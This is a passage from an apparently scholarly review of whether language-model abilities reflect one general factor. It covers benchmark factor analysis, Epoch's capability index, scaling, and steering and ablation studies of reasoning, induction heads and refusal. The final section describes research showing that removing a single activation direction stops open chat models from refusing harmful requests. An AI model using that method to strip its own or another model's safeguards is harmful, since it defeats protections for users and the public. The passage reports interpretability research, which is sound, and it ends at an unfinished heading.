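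A theory called mutualism holds that abilities start out separate and then help each other grow. In a simple version, two abilities $x$ and $y$ begin from independent starting points $a$ and $b$ and settle at

$$x = a + m\,y, \qquad y = b + m\,x$$

where $m$ sets how much each helps the other. If $a$ and $b$ vary equally across people, the correlation between $x$ and $y$ is $2m/(1+m^2)$. With $m = 0.3$ that is 0.55, even though nothing common lies behind the starting points. For language models, the equivalent would be that learning to write code makes a model better at mathematics and the reverse.

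These theories predict similar tables of scores but different effects of an intervention. Raising Spearman's $g$ should improve every score. Strengthening one of Thomson's 100 abilities should slightly improve about half the test scores and leave the rest unchanged. In the mutualism example, raising $a$ by 1 raises $x$ by 1.10 and $y$ by 0.33. None of the benchmark studies intervenes on an ability, so their data cannot distinguish between the theories.

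A factor across models also leaves out whatever the models have in common. If every model in the sample had the same reasoning mechanism, and it worked equally well in each, it would create no differences between them and so contribute nothing to the factor. A factor can also come from something outside the models.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies a similar distinction to how developers build models. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

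Benchmark scores can look much the same whether or not a single quantity inside the model produces them. Suppose a developer's spending adds an equal amount to each of its model's scores, and each score also varies independently. If spending contributes a variance of 3 and the independent part a variance of 1, any two benchmarks correlate at 3/4. With twelve benchmarks, the first principal component then explains 77% of the variance, about the same as in Zhu's data. The common cause in this example is the developer's budget, which nobody could find by examining a network.

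AI history has examples that resemble each world. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word in web text, but they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

In Epoch AI's own data, the first component accounts for about half of the variance and gives positive weights to all of Epoch's main benchmarks. The second component is only borderline larger than expected by chance. It gives positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

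Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, the same pattern could appear in a deep world where one ability accounts for most of a model's performance and specialised training adds a little. The component also depends on estimated data, since Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most similar models. Epoch AI regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as possibly stronger evidence, but notes that such training might still generalise well.

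Epoch AI suggests testing the idea with an unusual benchmark that models were not trained on, to see whether scores on it follow the general component. Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to this test. They adapted three psychological tests, in which a model completes a pattern, searches boxes for hidden tokens, or sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test barely correlated with that average (0.09). Models generally did worse with pictures than with text, so this may reflect weak vision rather than a separate reasoning ability, and ten models are too few to tell.

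Changing one ability in a single model and measuring the effect on its other abilities would give more direct evidence, so some researchers look for internal features responsible for reasoning.

### Is the factor only model scale?

Larger models generally score higher, so the general factor might be a measure of size. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of weights, with diminishing returns as models grew. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examines this using 4,395 models and 19 reasoning and language tasks. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. A curve fitted to the number of weights accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

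Kearns then removed the part of each task's scores that model size could predict. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell by about a fifth. Size accounts for some of the general factor, but scores on different tasks remain clearly correlated among models of similar size. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores on individual tasks.

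Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor illusory, because it splits into several in a model that includes size. The three largest have 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But unlike the standard model, this one also transforms the scores first to fit an S-shaped curve. When Kearns applied the transformation without including size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have split the factor. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to different data, the first factor's share went up.

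Including size improved the statistical fit after Kearns adjusted for the model's extra complexity. When Kearns withheld each task in turn and predicted its scores, the new model had a lower average error than a principal-components approach (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Predictions from size alone had an average error of 3.561. Kearns does not claim that any of these results are causal.

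The leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead of size. A curve fitted to the date accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered this factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range for the drop, −5.3 to 32.7 points, includes zero. Krakauer made the same adjustment on five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Release date is a proxy for everything that improves over time, including size, data and training methods.

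Developers can also vary size deliberately. Ilić and Gignac describe a 2023 experiment that tested Google's language model PaLM 2 at four sizes, from 3.86 to 16.1 billion weights. Performance on 27 benchmarks rose with size, though not linearly on every test. Size therefore predicts scores and can also be used to raise them. It is not the only cause, because models of the same size often score differently.

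Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two claims about what scale does. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on unseen data falls as a power law of the computing power used in training:

$$L = a\,C^{k}$$

where $L$ is the error, measured as a loss, $C$ is the computing power, $a$ is a constant, and $k$ is negative. One set of early measurements found values of $k$ between −0.07 and −0.35, depending on the task. Ten times the computing power then cuts the loss by between 15% and 55%. A researcher can refute this hypothesis by training larger models and finding that the loss stops falling.

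The strong hypothesis adds that new abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can refute it, because its supporters do not specify which ability will appear or when. The weak hypothesis is testable but concerns only the loss, and people care about scale mainly for the abilities it is supposed to bring.

The choice of score can also make a smooth improvement look sudden. If an answer has ten tokens and counts only when all ten are right, a model with 80% accuracy per token succeeds about 11% of the time. At 90% per token it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. One steadily improving quantity could therefore produce apparent jumps at different times on different benchmarks. But many separate abilities that all improve with scale could equally well produce a smooth curve on every benchmark.

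### Epoch AI's index and its arbitrary intervals

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even when they have not taken the same tests. Epoch AI gives each model a capability $C_m$, and gives each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score, as a proportion, is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

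Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The scores cannot establish this. Defining $A_m = e^{C_m}$ and $B_b = e^{D_b}$ turns the formula into

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_m^{\alpha_b}}{A_m^{\alpha_b} + B_b^{\alpha_b}}$$

which gives exactly the same expected score for every model on every benchmark. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1:

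| Model | Capability as C | Capability as A | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.00 | 27% |
| Second | 1 | 2.72 | 50% |
| Third | 2 | 7.39 | 73% |

The two improvements are equal on the $C$ scale, but the second is 2.7 times as large on the $A$ scale. Steady progress on the $C$ scale therefore appears as acceleration on the $A$ scale. Changing the scale preserves the order of the models and their expected scores but changes the sizes of the gaps between models, much as rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its outputs.

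A fixed step in $C$ always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, which is one argument for using the $C$ scale. But the factor differs between benchmarks with different slopes, and the odds of answering benchmark questions are only a proxy for what a model can do. Epoch AI accepts that other quantities need not be linear in the index. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. At 5 points per doubling, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to a time horizon 16 times as long.

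Epoch AI also treats a change in the index's slope over time as a sign of faster or slower progress, which again assumes that the intervals are meaningful. The mix of benchmarks can also affect the slope. If newer benchmarks concentrate on programming and multi-step reasoning, the index shifts towards those skills, and models trained for them will appear to improve faster in general.

### More than one dimension

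A single number cannot correctly predict the results of two test-takers who each beat the other on some test. Most people find the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark easier than graduate-level science questions, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern. An index that correctly predicts that a person will beat a model on the puzzles must also predict that the person will beat it on the science questions. Such reversals are smaller among language models, which is partly why one factor fits their scores so well.

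Estimates of the number of factors vary widely. Zhu's review includes a study that found three factors in 29 models, while *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The count of eight relied partly on Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. This rule is a weak basis for the count because it would keep more than a dozen factors even in random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks.

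Parallel analysis has the opposite weakness when one component dominates. In Krakauer's analysis of 22 models on four benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 4 and the first is 3.73. That leaves only 0.27 for the other three, so the second could not have passed the test, which required more than 1.30. The same is true of six of the seven cases Krakauer tested. These results therefore give no reason to think a second ability is absent.

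In Zhu's data, a second component could have passed the threshold, but only with difficulty. The first component had an eigenvalue of 9.53 out of a total of 12, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second needed an eigenvalue above 1.57, almost two-thirds of that remainder. It reached 0.91, though this was still about four times an equal share of the remainder.

Zhu mainly asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure something distinct, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form their own. Zhu then predicted the scores on each economic benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks. A model's average score on those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%.

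The gain is small, but its uncertainty range excludes zero. Three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better, so the additional information is not specific to economic tasks. The result holds for linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reverses for methods that combine many decision trees. Zhu concludes that a benchmark's makers should run both kinds of test and state which one it passed.

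Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes ADeLe, a method that rates each task on 18 dimensions, such as how much attention or reasoning it demands. A model's results on many rated tasks give a profile of its strengths, which the researchers use to predict whether it will succeed on a new task. They found that profiles differ with a model's size, family and way of reasoning. They also argue that studies disagree about whether AI can reason partly because the studies' tests demand different levels of the same abilities. Like the general factor, the 18 dimensions describe performance, and a model need not have a separate mechanism for each.

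## Interventions on one feature said to carry an ability

Experiments that change a feature while a model runs have supported two prominent claims about abilities. The first is that a single direction controls whether a language model reasons or recalls. The second is that one kind of attention head is responsible for most of what models learn from their prompts.

### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

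Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, propose that a language model sometimes applies general rules and sometimes relies on examples from its training. They suggest that the activation along one direction controls how much it does each.

They built the direction as a difference of means, the method that other researchers have used for sentiment and refusal. One set of questions needed reasoning, such as working out (5 + 2) × 3, and the other needed recall, such as naming the capital of the United States. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, just before the model begins its answer. The questions came from six datasets:

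- Reasoning: GSM8K (school maths problems), MGSM (similar problems in ten other languages) and part of MMLU-Pro (exam questions with ten options each).
- Recall: PopQA (factual questions), the humanities section of the Chinese exam set C-Eval and the rest of MMLU-Pro.

The researchers split MMLU-Pro by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate how much reasoning each question needs, from 0 to 1, and counting questions rated above 0.5 as reasoning questions.

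The tests covered four families of open models (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2) with 7 to 9 billion weights, each before and after training to follow instructions. In all eight models, most reasoning questions had a positive projection and most recall questions a negative one, especially in the middle layers. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary. On MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation between the projection and GPT-4o's rating was 0.84 for Llama 3 and 0.75 for Mistral.

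Hong and colleagues argue that the direction captures reasoning and not surface wording, because it separates the reasoning and recall sets across subjects, languages and question formats. But the direction may instead track numbers and calculation, because of how the questions were scored. Hong and colleagues told GPT-4o to add 0.5 if a question contains numbers or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation and 0.2 for a unit conversion. A question about how far a car travels in two hours at 50 km per hour would therefore score 0.8. Their instructions also include a legal question about an apartment owner's liability, which they describe as needing multi-step reasoning but score 0.35, putting it in the recall set.

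The rating thus largely measures calculation, and a direction that only detected numbers would correlate well with it. Maths problems contain numbers in every language, so the separation across languages doesn't rule this out. The correlation is also partly built in, because the same ratings were used to sort the MMLU-Pro questions into sets. A stronger test would compare recall questions full of numbers, such as the dates of battles, with logic puzzles that have none.

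A positive projection also doesn't mean that the model can answer the question. Questions from the reasoning sets mostly had positive projections, but OLMo 2 solved only 11.5% of the GSM8K problems and Mistral only 12.0% of the MGSM problems. The direction seems to indicate what kind of question the model has received rather than whether the model can solve it.

### What steering gained

Hong and colleagues then steered the four base models, pushing activations towards the reasoning side on the reasoning datasets and towards the recall side on the others. For each dataset, they tried strengths in steps of 0.05 on validation questions and kept the best. The table gives the gains in test accuracy, in percentage points.

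| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA | C-Eval humanities | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The median gain is 2.2 points. The two parts of MMLU-Pro gained 7.8 points on average, and the other four datasets gained 2.0. Since the two parts needed steering in opposite directions, a user with a mixed set of questions would have to classify each one first.

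Choosing the strength on separate validation questions guards against mistaking luck for a gain, but it doesn't show that this particular direction was responsible. Models could write at most 200 tokens per answer, so any change that made them finish sooner, or state the answer in the expected format, could have raised their scores. Hong and colleagues did not report the natural control, which is tuning the strength of random directions of the same length in the same way and measuring how much scores improve.

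The lack of a control matters most in their smallest experiment. They collected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and whose projection disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. Steering the projection to the "right" side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. But accuracy could only go up from 0, and guessing at random among the other nine options would give 11%. Because the sample included only wrong answers, the experiment also couldn't show whether steering would have made correct answers wrong.

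Their best evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 GSM8K problems and makes 50 versions of each by changing the numbers and other details. Pushing towards the reasoning side improved all four models on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. Pushing the other way hurt GSM-Symbolic more than GSM8K, and it improved the recall part of MMLU-Pro. A random direction would be unlikely to have opposite effects on the two kinds of question, so this is fair evidence that the direction controls something, though it is less clear what. A direction that made a model work through a calculation before answering could produce the same pattern.

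### Random directions, tuning and the word "To"

Other studies have used random directions as a control. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) added reasoning directions from a language model to Qwen2.5-VL, which handles both images and text. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 66.6% to 68.3%. Random directions of the same length gave 66.4%, so the choice of direction mattered, though the gain was only 1.7 points.

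How well a random direction works can depend on how finely researchers tune the steering strength. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) steered models on 11 tasks with random directions, and with a single neuron in each block of layers. These rarely worked at a fixed strength. They did much better when the method adjusted the strength to the context, though still worse on average than directions chosen for the task. Hong and colleagues set only one strength per dataset, which gives a random direction far less room to succeed. The result is therefore a reason to run a random-direction control, but not an estimate of what the control would show.

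Some reasoning directions barely help. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a vector derived from prompts raised the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights on 500 maths problems by 0.2 percentage points, or one problem.

Researchers can also train steering vectors instead of computing them from two sets of questions. They freeze the model's weights, start with a vector of zeros at each layer and adjust these vectors by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that such vectors performed almost as well as retraining the whole model in nearly all the combinations of model and dataset it tested.

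In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained one layer's vector at a time to study how these vectors work. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training, mostly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When they instead put "To" at the end of each prompt, without the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In a Llama model, the favoured word was "Step" and the effect was weaker.

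A one-word change to the prompt therefore produced a larger gain than 22 of the 24 entries in Hong and colleagues' table. The comparison is rough because the models and benchmarks differ, but it shows how much a model's maths score can depend on how its answer begins. Some vectors do more than supply an opening word. The one trained at the second-to-last layer produced a larger gain and worked mainly through that layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

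### Other searches for a reasoning feature

*Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (2025) comes closest to a replication. It derived directions from contrasting prompts and added them at the middle layer of Pythia and Mistral models, which improved the models' results on an inductive task, a deductive task and GSM8K. It concludes, more cautiously than Hong and colleagues, that reasoning can "in part" be understood as encoded in these activations.

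Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features that distinguish reasoning from other text respond to more than the phrases typical of reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 sparse-autoencoder features whose activation differed most between the two kinds of text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into ordinary text. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

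Another language model then looked for counterexamples to up to 20 of the remaining features in each combination. It wrote non-reasoning text that activated them, often with phrases like "Let's break down", and reworded reasoning text so that they stayed inactive. None of the 248 features passed. The test was strict, because the model had up to ten attempts and a feature that responded to both reasoning and its typical phrases would fail. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning might be spread over many features. Still, Hong and colleagues also chose their direction by contrasting two kinds of text, and they did not look for counterexamples to it.

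In a small steering test, Ma and colleagues amplified three of these features in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They tested only one strength, twice each feature's highest natural activation, so accuracy may have fallen only because the amplification was too strong.

A feature that tracks success may not cause it. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a very small model, with 3 million weights, on a number puzzle. For example, it has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. A typical solution tries 6 × 75 = 450, goes back, and finds 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. After every step, one can calculate whether the target is still reachable.

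Simple probes on the activations could predict whether the model would succeed. By the end of a solution, they scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one about 94% of the time. Nwadike and colleagues then steered with directions from the probes, from differences of means, and from an optimisation that directly made correct answers more likely. Although the probes predicted success well, none of these directions consistently improved the model's results. A larger model might respond differently. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, across 50 behaviours, the distance between the two groups of activations did not predict how well steering worked. The clean separation that Hong and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that their direction controls anything.

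A different account divides reasoning into several steps that a model must use at the right time. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) found mostly distinct directions for backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge. Steering with these directions changed how often each behaviour appeared, but the researchers didn't measure whether the answers improved.

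A later paper by the same group, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), compares base models with the reasoning, or "thinking", models that developers made from them by further training. The researchers sorted the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories and trained one steering vector per category for the base model. They then ran both models side by side. Whenever the models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the thinking model's activations to choose which vector to add to the base model.

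Steering base models closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between them and four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning. The largest base model went from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K with steering on about 12% of tokens, while its thinking version scored 97.2%. Steering closed only 11% of the gap for four models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning.

The controls, on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, are more thorough than in most steering studies:

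| Version of the method | Gap closed, 1.5B model | Gap closed, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | about 77% | about 77% |
| Category chosen at random | 20–28% | 20–28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% | −13% |
| Steering at random tokens | −8% | 28% |

The result depends on the vectors, on which one is applied, and on when. The thinking model selects the vector and the timing at every step, so a model that can already solve the problems is guiding the base model throughout. The result suggests that the base model can carry out many of the steps when their timing is set for it. If so, one direction applied at constant strength is unlikely to account for the whole ability.

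### Induction heads

Language models can pick up a pattern or a task from their prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that one kind of attention head does most of this work. The head continues repeated sequences. If the text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it works as follows:

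1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next one, so the activation at "sat" records that "cat" came before it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for earlier tokens whose record matches "cat" and finds "sat".
3. It raises the logit of "sat", so the model becomes more likely to continue with that word.

The same procedure works for any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so Olsson and colleagues used repeated random sequences to identify induction heads. They suggested that similar heads in large models also match words that are alike but not identical, which could account for many more kinds of in-context learning than copying.

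"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, this difference was below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads appeared during the same period. Models with one layer showed neither change, and they cannot form induction heads, which need a head in one layer to use the output of a head in an earlier layer.

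The timing could be a coincidence of another kind, as Olsson and colleagues point out. Models might learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would help with induction heads and much else. So they changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head finds tokens by their keys, and the altered version blends each token's key $k_j$ with the key of the token before it:

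$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1 - s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $s$ between 0 and 1 for each head. A single head can then find the token that follows an earlier "cat" without help from another layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning comes from ablation. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had feed-forward parts, the heads clearly contributed, but the evidence that they accounted for most in-context learning was weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-size models and rated the evidence there as correlational.

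### Function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which other researchers had found in 2023. Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", an induction head that matched the arrow would promote "cold" or "short", both wrong. Function-vector heads instead produce a pattern that represents the task, in this case giving the opposite of a word.

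To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the prompt so that the examples no longer show the task, then replace one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They removed 1% to 20% of the attention heads, starting with those that scored highest as function-vector heads or as induction heads, by replacing each head's output with its average. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did.

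Part of that harm came from heads that perform both functions. The top 2% of heads for each type overlapped little, and in seven models not at all. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile as induction heads, and vice versa. So Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment without removing any head in the top 2% of the other type. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did a lot of harm. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

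This control is strong evidence against induction heads as the main way larger models learn tasks from examples. The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them by their effect on this kind of task but select induction heads by where they attend. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by using different tasks to select heads and to measure accuracy.

They also repeated the ablations with Olsson and colleagues' measure, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. By this measure, removing induction heads reduced in-context learning more than removing function-vector heads did in models with more than 345 million weights, though the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using two definitions of in-context learning, and a feature that supports the ability under one definition may not support it under the other.

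Ablating a finished model also does not show how the model learned. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Induction heads might therefore be a necessary stage in developing function-vector heads, even if the finished model does not need them. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training.

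Yin and Steinhardt also tested function-vector heads by adding their output. They summed the heads' average outputs for one task and inserted the sum into prompts with shuffled answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, though not in Pythia-2.8B. But each task needs its own vector, and the vector mainly selects which task the rest of the model does. A vector for "give the opposite" would not help a model that had never learned any opposites.

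### How far the results extend

An intervention shows what a feature does in the models, inputs and strengths tested, and the effect can reverse in a new setting. Sinii and colleagues transferred trained steering vectors between closely related models and scored the benefit, with 1 equal to the gain from a model's own vectors. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.94 in the version trained to follow instructions. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored −0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which performed worse with them than with no steering.

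Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *RealControlBench* that steering's gains on the original maths problems did not consistently carry over to other problem sets. This is a particular concern for the gains Hong and colleagues reported, because they chose a new steering strength for each dataset.

The clearest case is a direction for backtracking that *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computed from a base model's activations. Adding it to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as reliably as adding a direction computed from the reasoning model itself. Adding either direction to the base model did not make it backtrack. The base model already contained the direction but lacked whatever the reasoning model had learned to do with it.

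## Interventions on one direction said to carry refusal or misalignment

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Refusal is a natural candidate for a single-quantity explanation because refusals look much alike ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a model usually either refuses or complies. Researchers have since proposed similar explanations for a form of misalignment in which a model that has learned one narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

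### The claim that one direction mediates refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction in the activations that affected refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

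Adding and removing the direction both worked across 13 models, which is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal. If only adding had worked, the direction might have forced apologetic text without being something the model normally uses. If only removing had worked, the removal might have damaged something that refusal depends on, such as the model's grasp of the request.

The phrase "mediated by a single direction" suggests that refusal has only one route through the model. The two-way test can't establish this, because a search can stop at the first direction that works. The test also doesn't show what the direction represents. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, point out that Arditi and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from two unrelated collections, which may differ in more than harm. Itai and colleagues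 instead wrote pairs of requests that shared a template and differed only in the part that should make the model decline. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, directions from these pairs changed behaviour more than directions from unrelated collections did.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for whole regions in which every direction passes the two-way test. Each region is a cone, which contains every mixture

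$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $n$ perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$, apart from zero. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Five is a rough figure, because more of the directions in a cone had weak effects as its dimension grew, and smaller models lost strength sooner.

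These cones show that more than one direction controls refusal, but a single quantity could still control it, as the $a + b$ example shows. Pushing an activation of (0, 0) by 1.5 along any mixture of the $a$ and $b$ directions raises the sum to at least 1.5, past the threshold of 1, so the behaviour starts. Removing any such mixture from the ordinary high input, (0.8, 0.8), leaves a sum between 0 and 0.8, so the behaviour stops. Every direction in this two-dimensional cone can therefore start and stop the behaviour, even though the behaviour depends only on the sum.

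Wollschläger and colleagues looked for evidence that their directions work separately. When they removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers because the layers in between mix them, so being perpendicular is not enough. They therefore defined two directions as representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other as strongly present as before. They found several such directions that still affected refusal far more than random ones, though each further direction had a smaller effect.

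This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are, but $a$ and $b$ would pass a similar test even though both act through one sum. Removing $a$ from (0.8, 0.8) leaves $b$ at 0.8. Two representations can be independent where a researcher measures them and still feed the same later step. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which they list as a limitation because it may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

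Their benchmark results show that the original direction, the difference of means, carries more than refusal. Removing it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 3 to 8 points in all seven models they list. Removing a direction that carried only refusal should have had little effect on those questions.

### Judging harm and declining to answer

A model might decline a request because it has classed the request as harmful. In that case the judgement and the decision are two quantities, and the difference of means could mix them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by looking at the model's mistakes, where judgement and decision differ. The model refuses some harmless requests (a question about how to "kill the lights" sounds violent) and answers some harmful ones.

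They compared activations at the end of the user's request and just before the reply begins. At the end of the request, wrongly refused harmless requests resembled other harmless ones, and wrongly answered harmful requests resembled other harmful ones. Just before the reply, activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. The difference of means gave a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

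Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, though the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. By this measure alone, the two directions seem to control the same thing.

Zhao and colleagues then devised a task in which the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction should have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction switched the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction switched the answer to "No", but subtracting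 the refusal direction did not.

Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", the wrong answer. The direction may therefore represent little more than a tendency to begin replies negatively. Zhao and colleagues also interpret it as a surface signal.

The two quantities also predict different things. Zhao and colleagues used closeness to the harmful group as a detector and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to flag unsafe text. On harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, the detector was right 79% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and Llama Guard 3 was right 50% to 84% of the time. A projection onto a refusal direction could not identify these requests as harmless, because the models had refused them.

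### Eleven kinds of refusal

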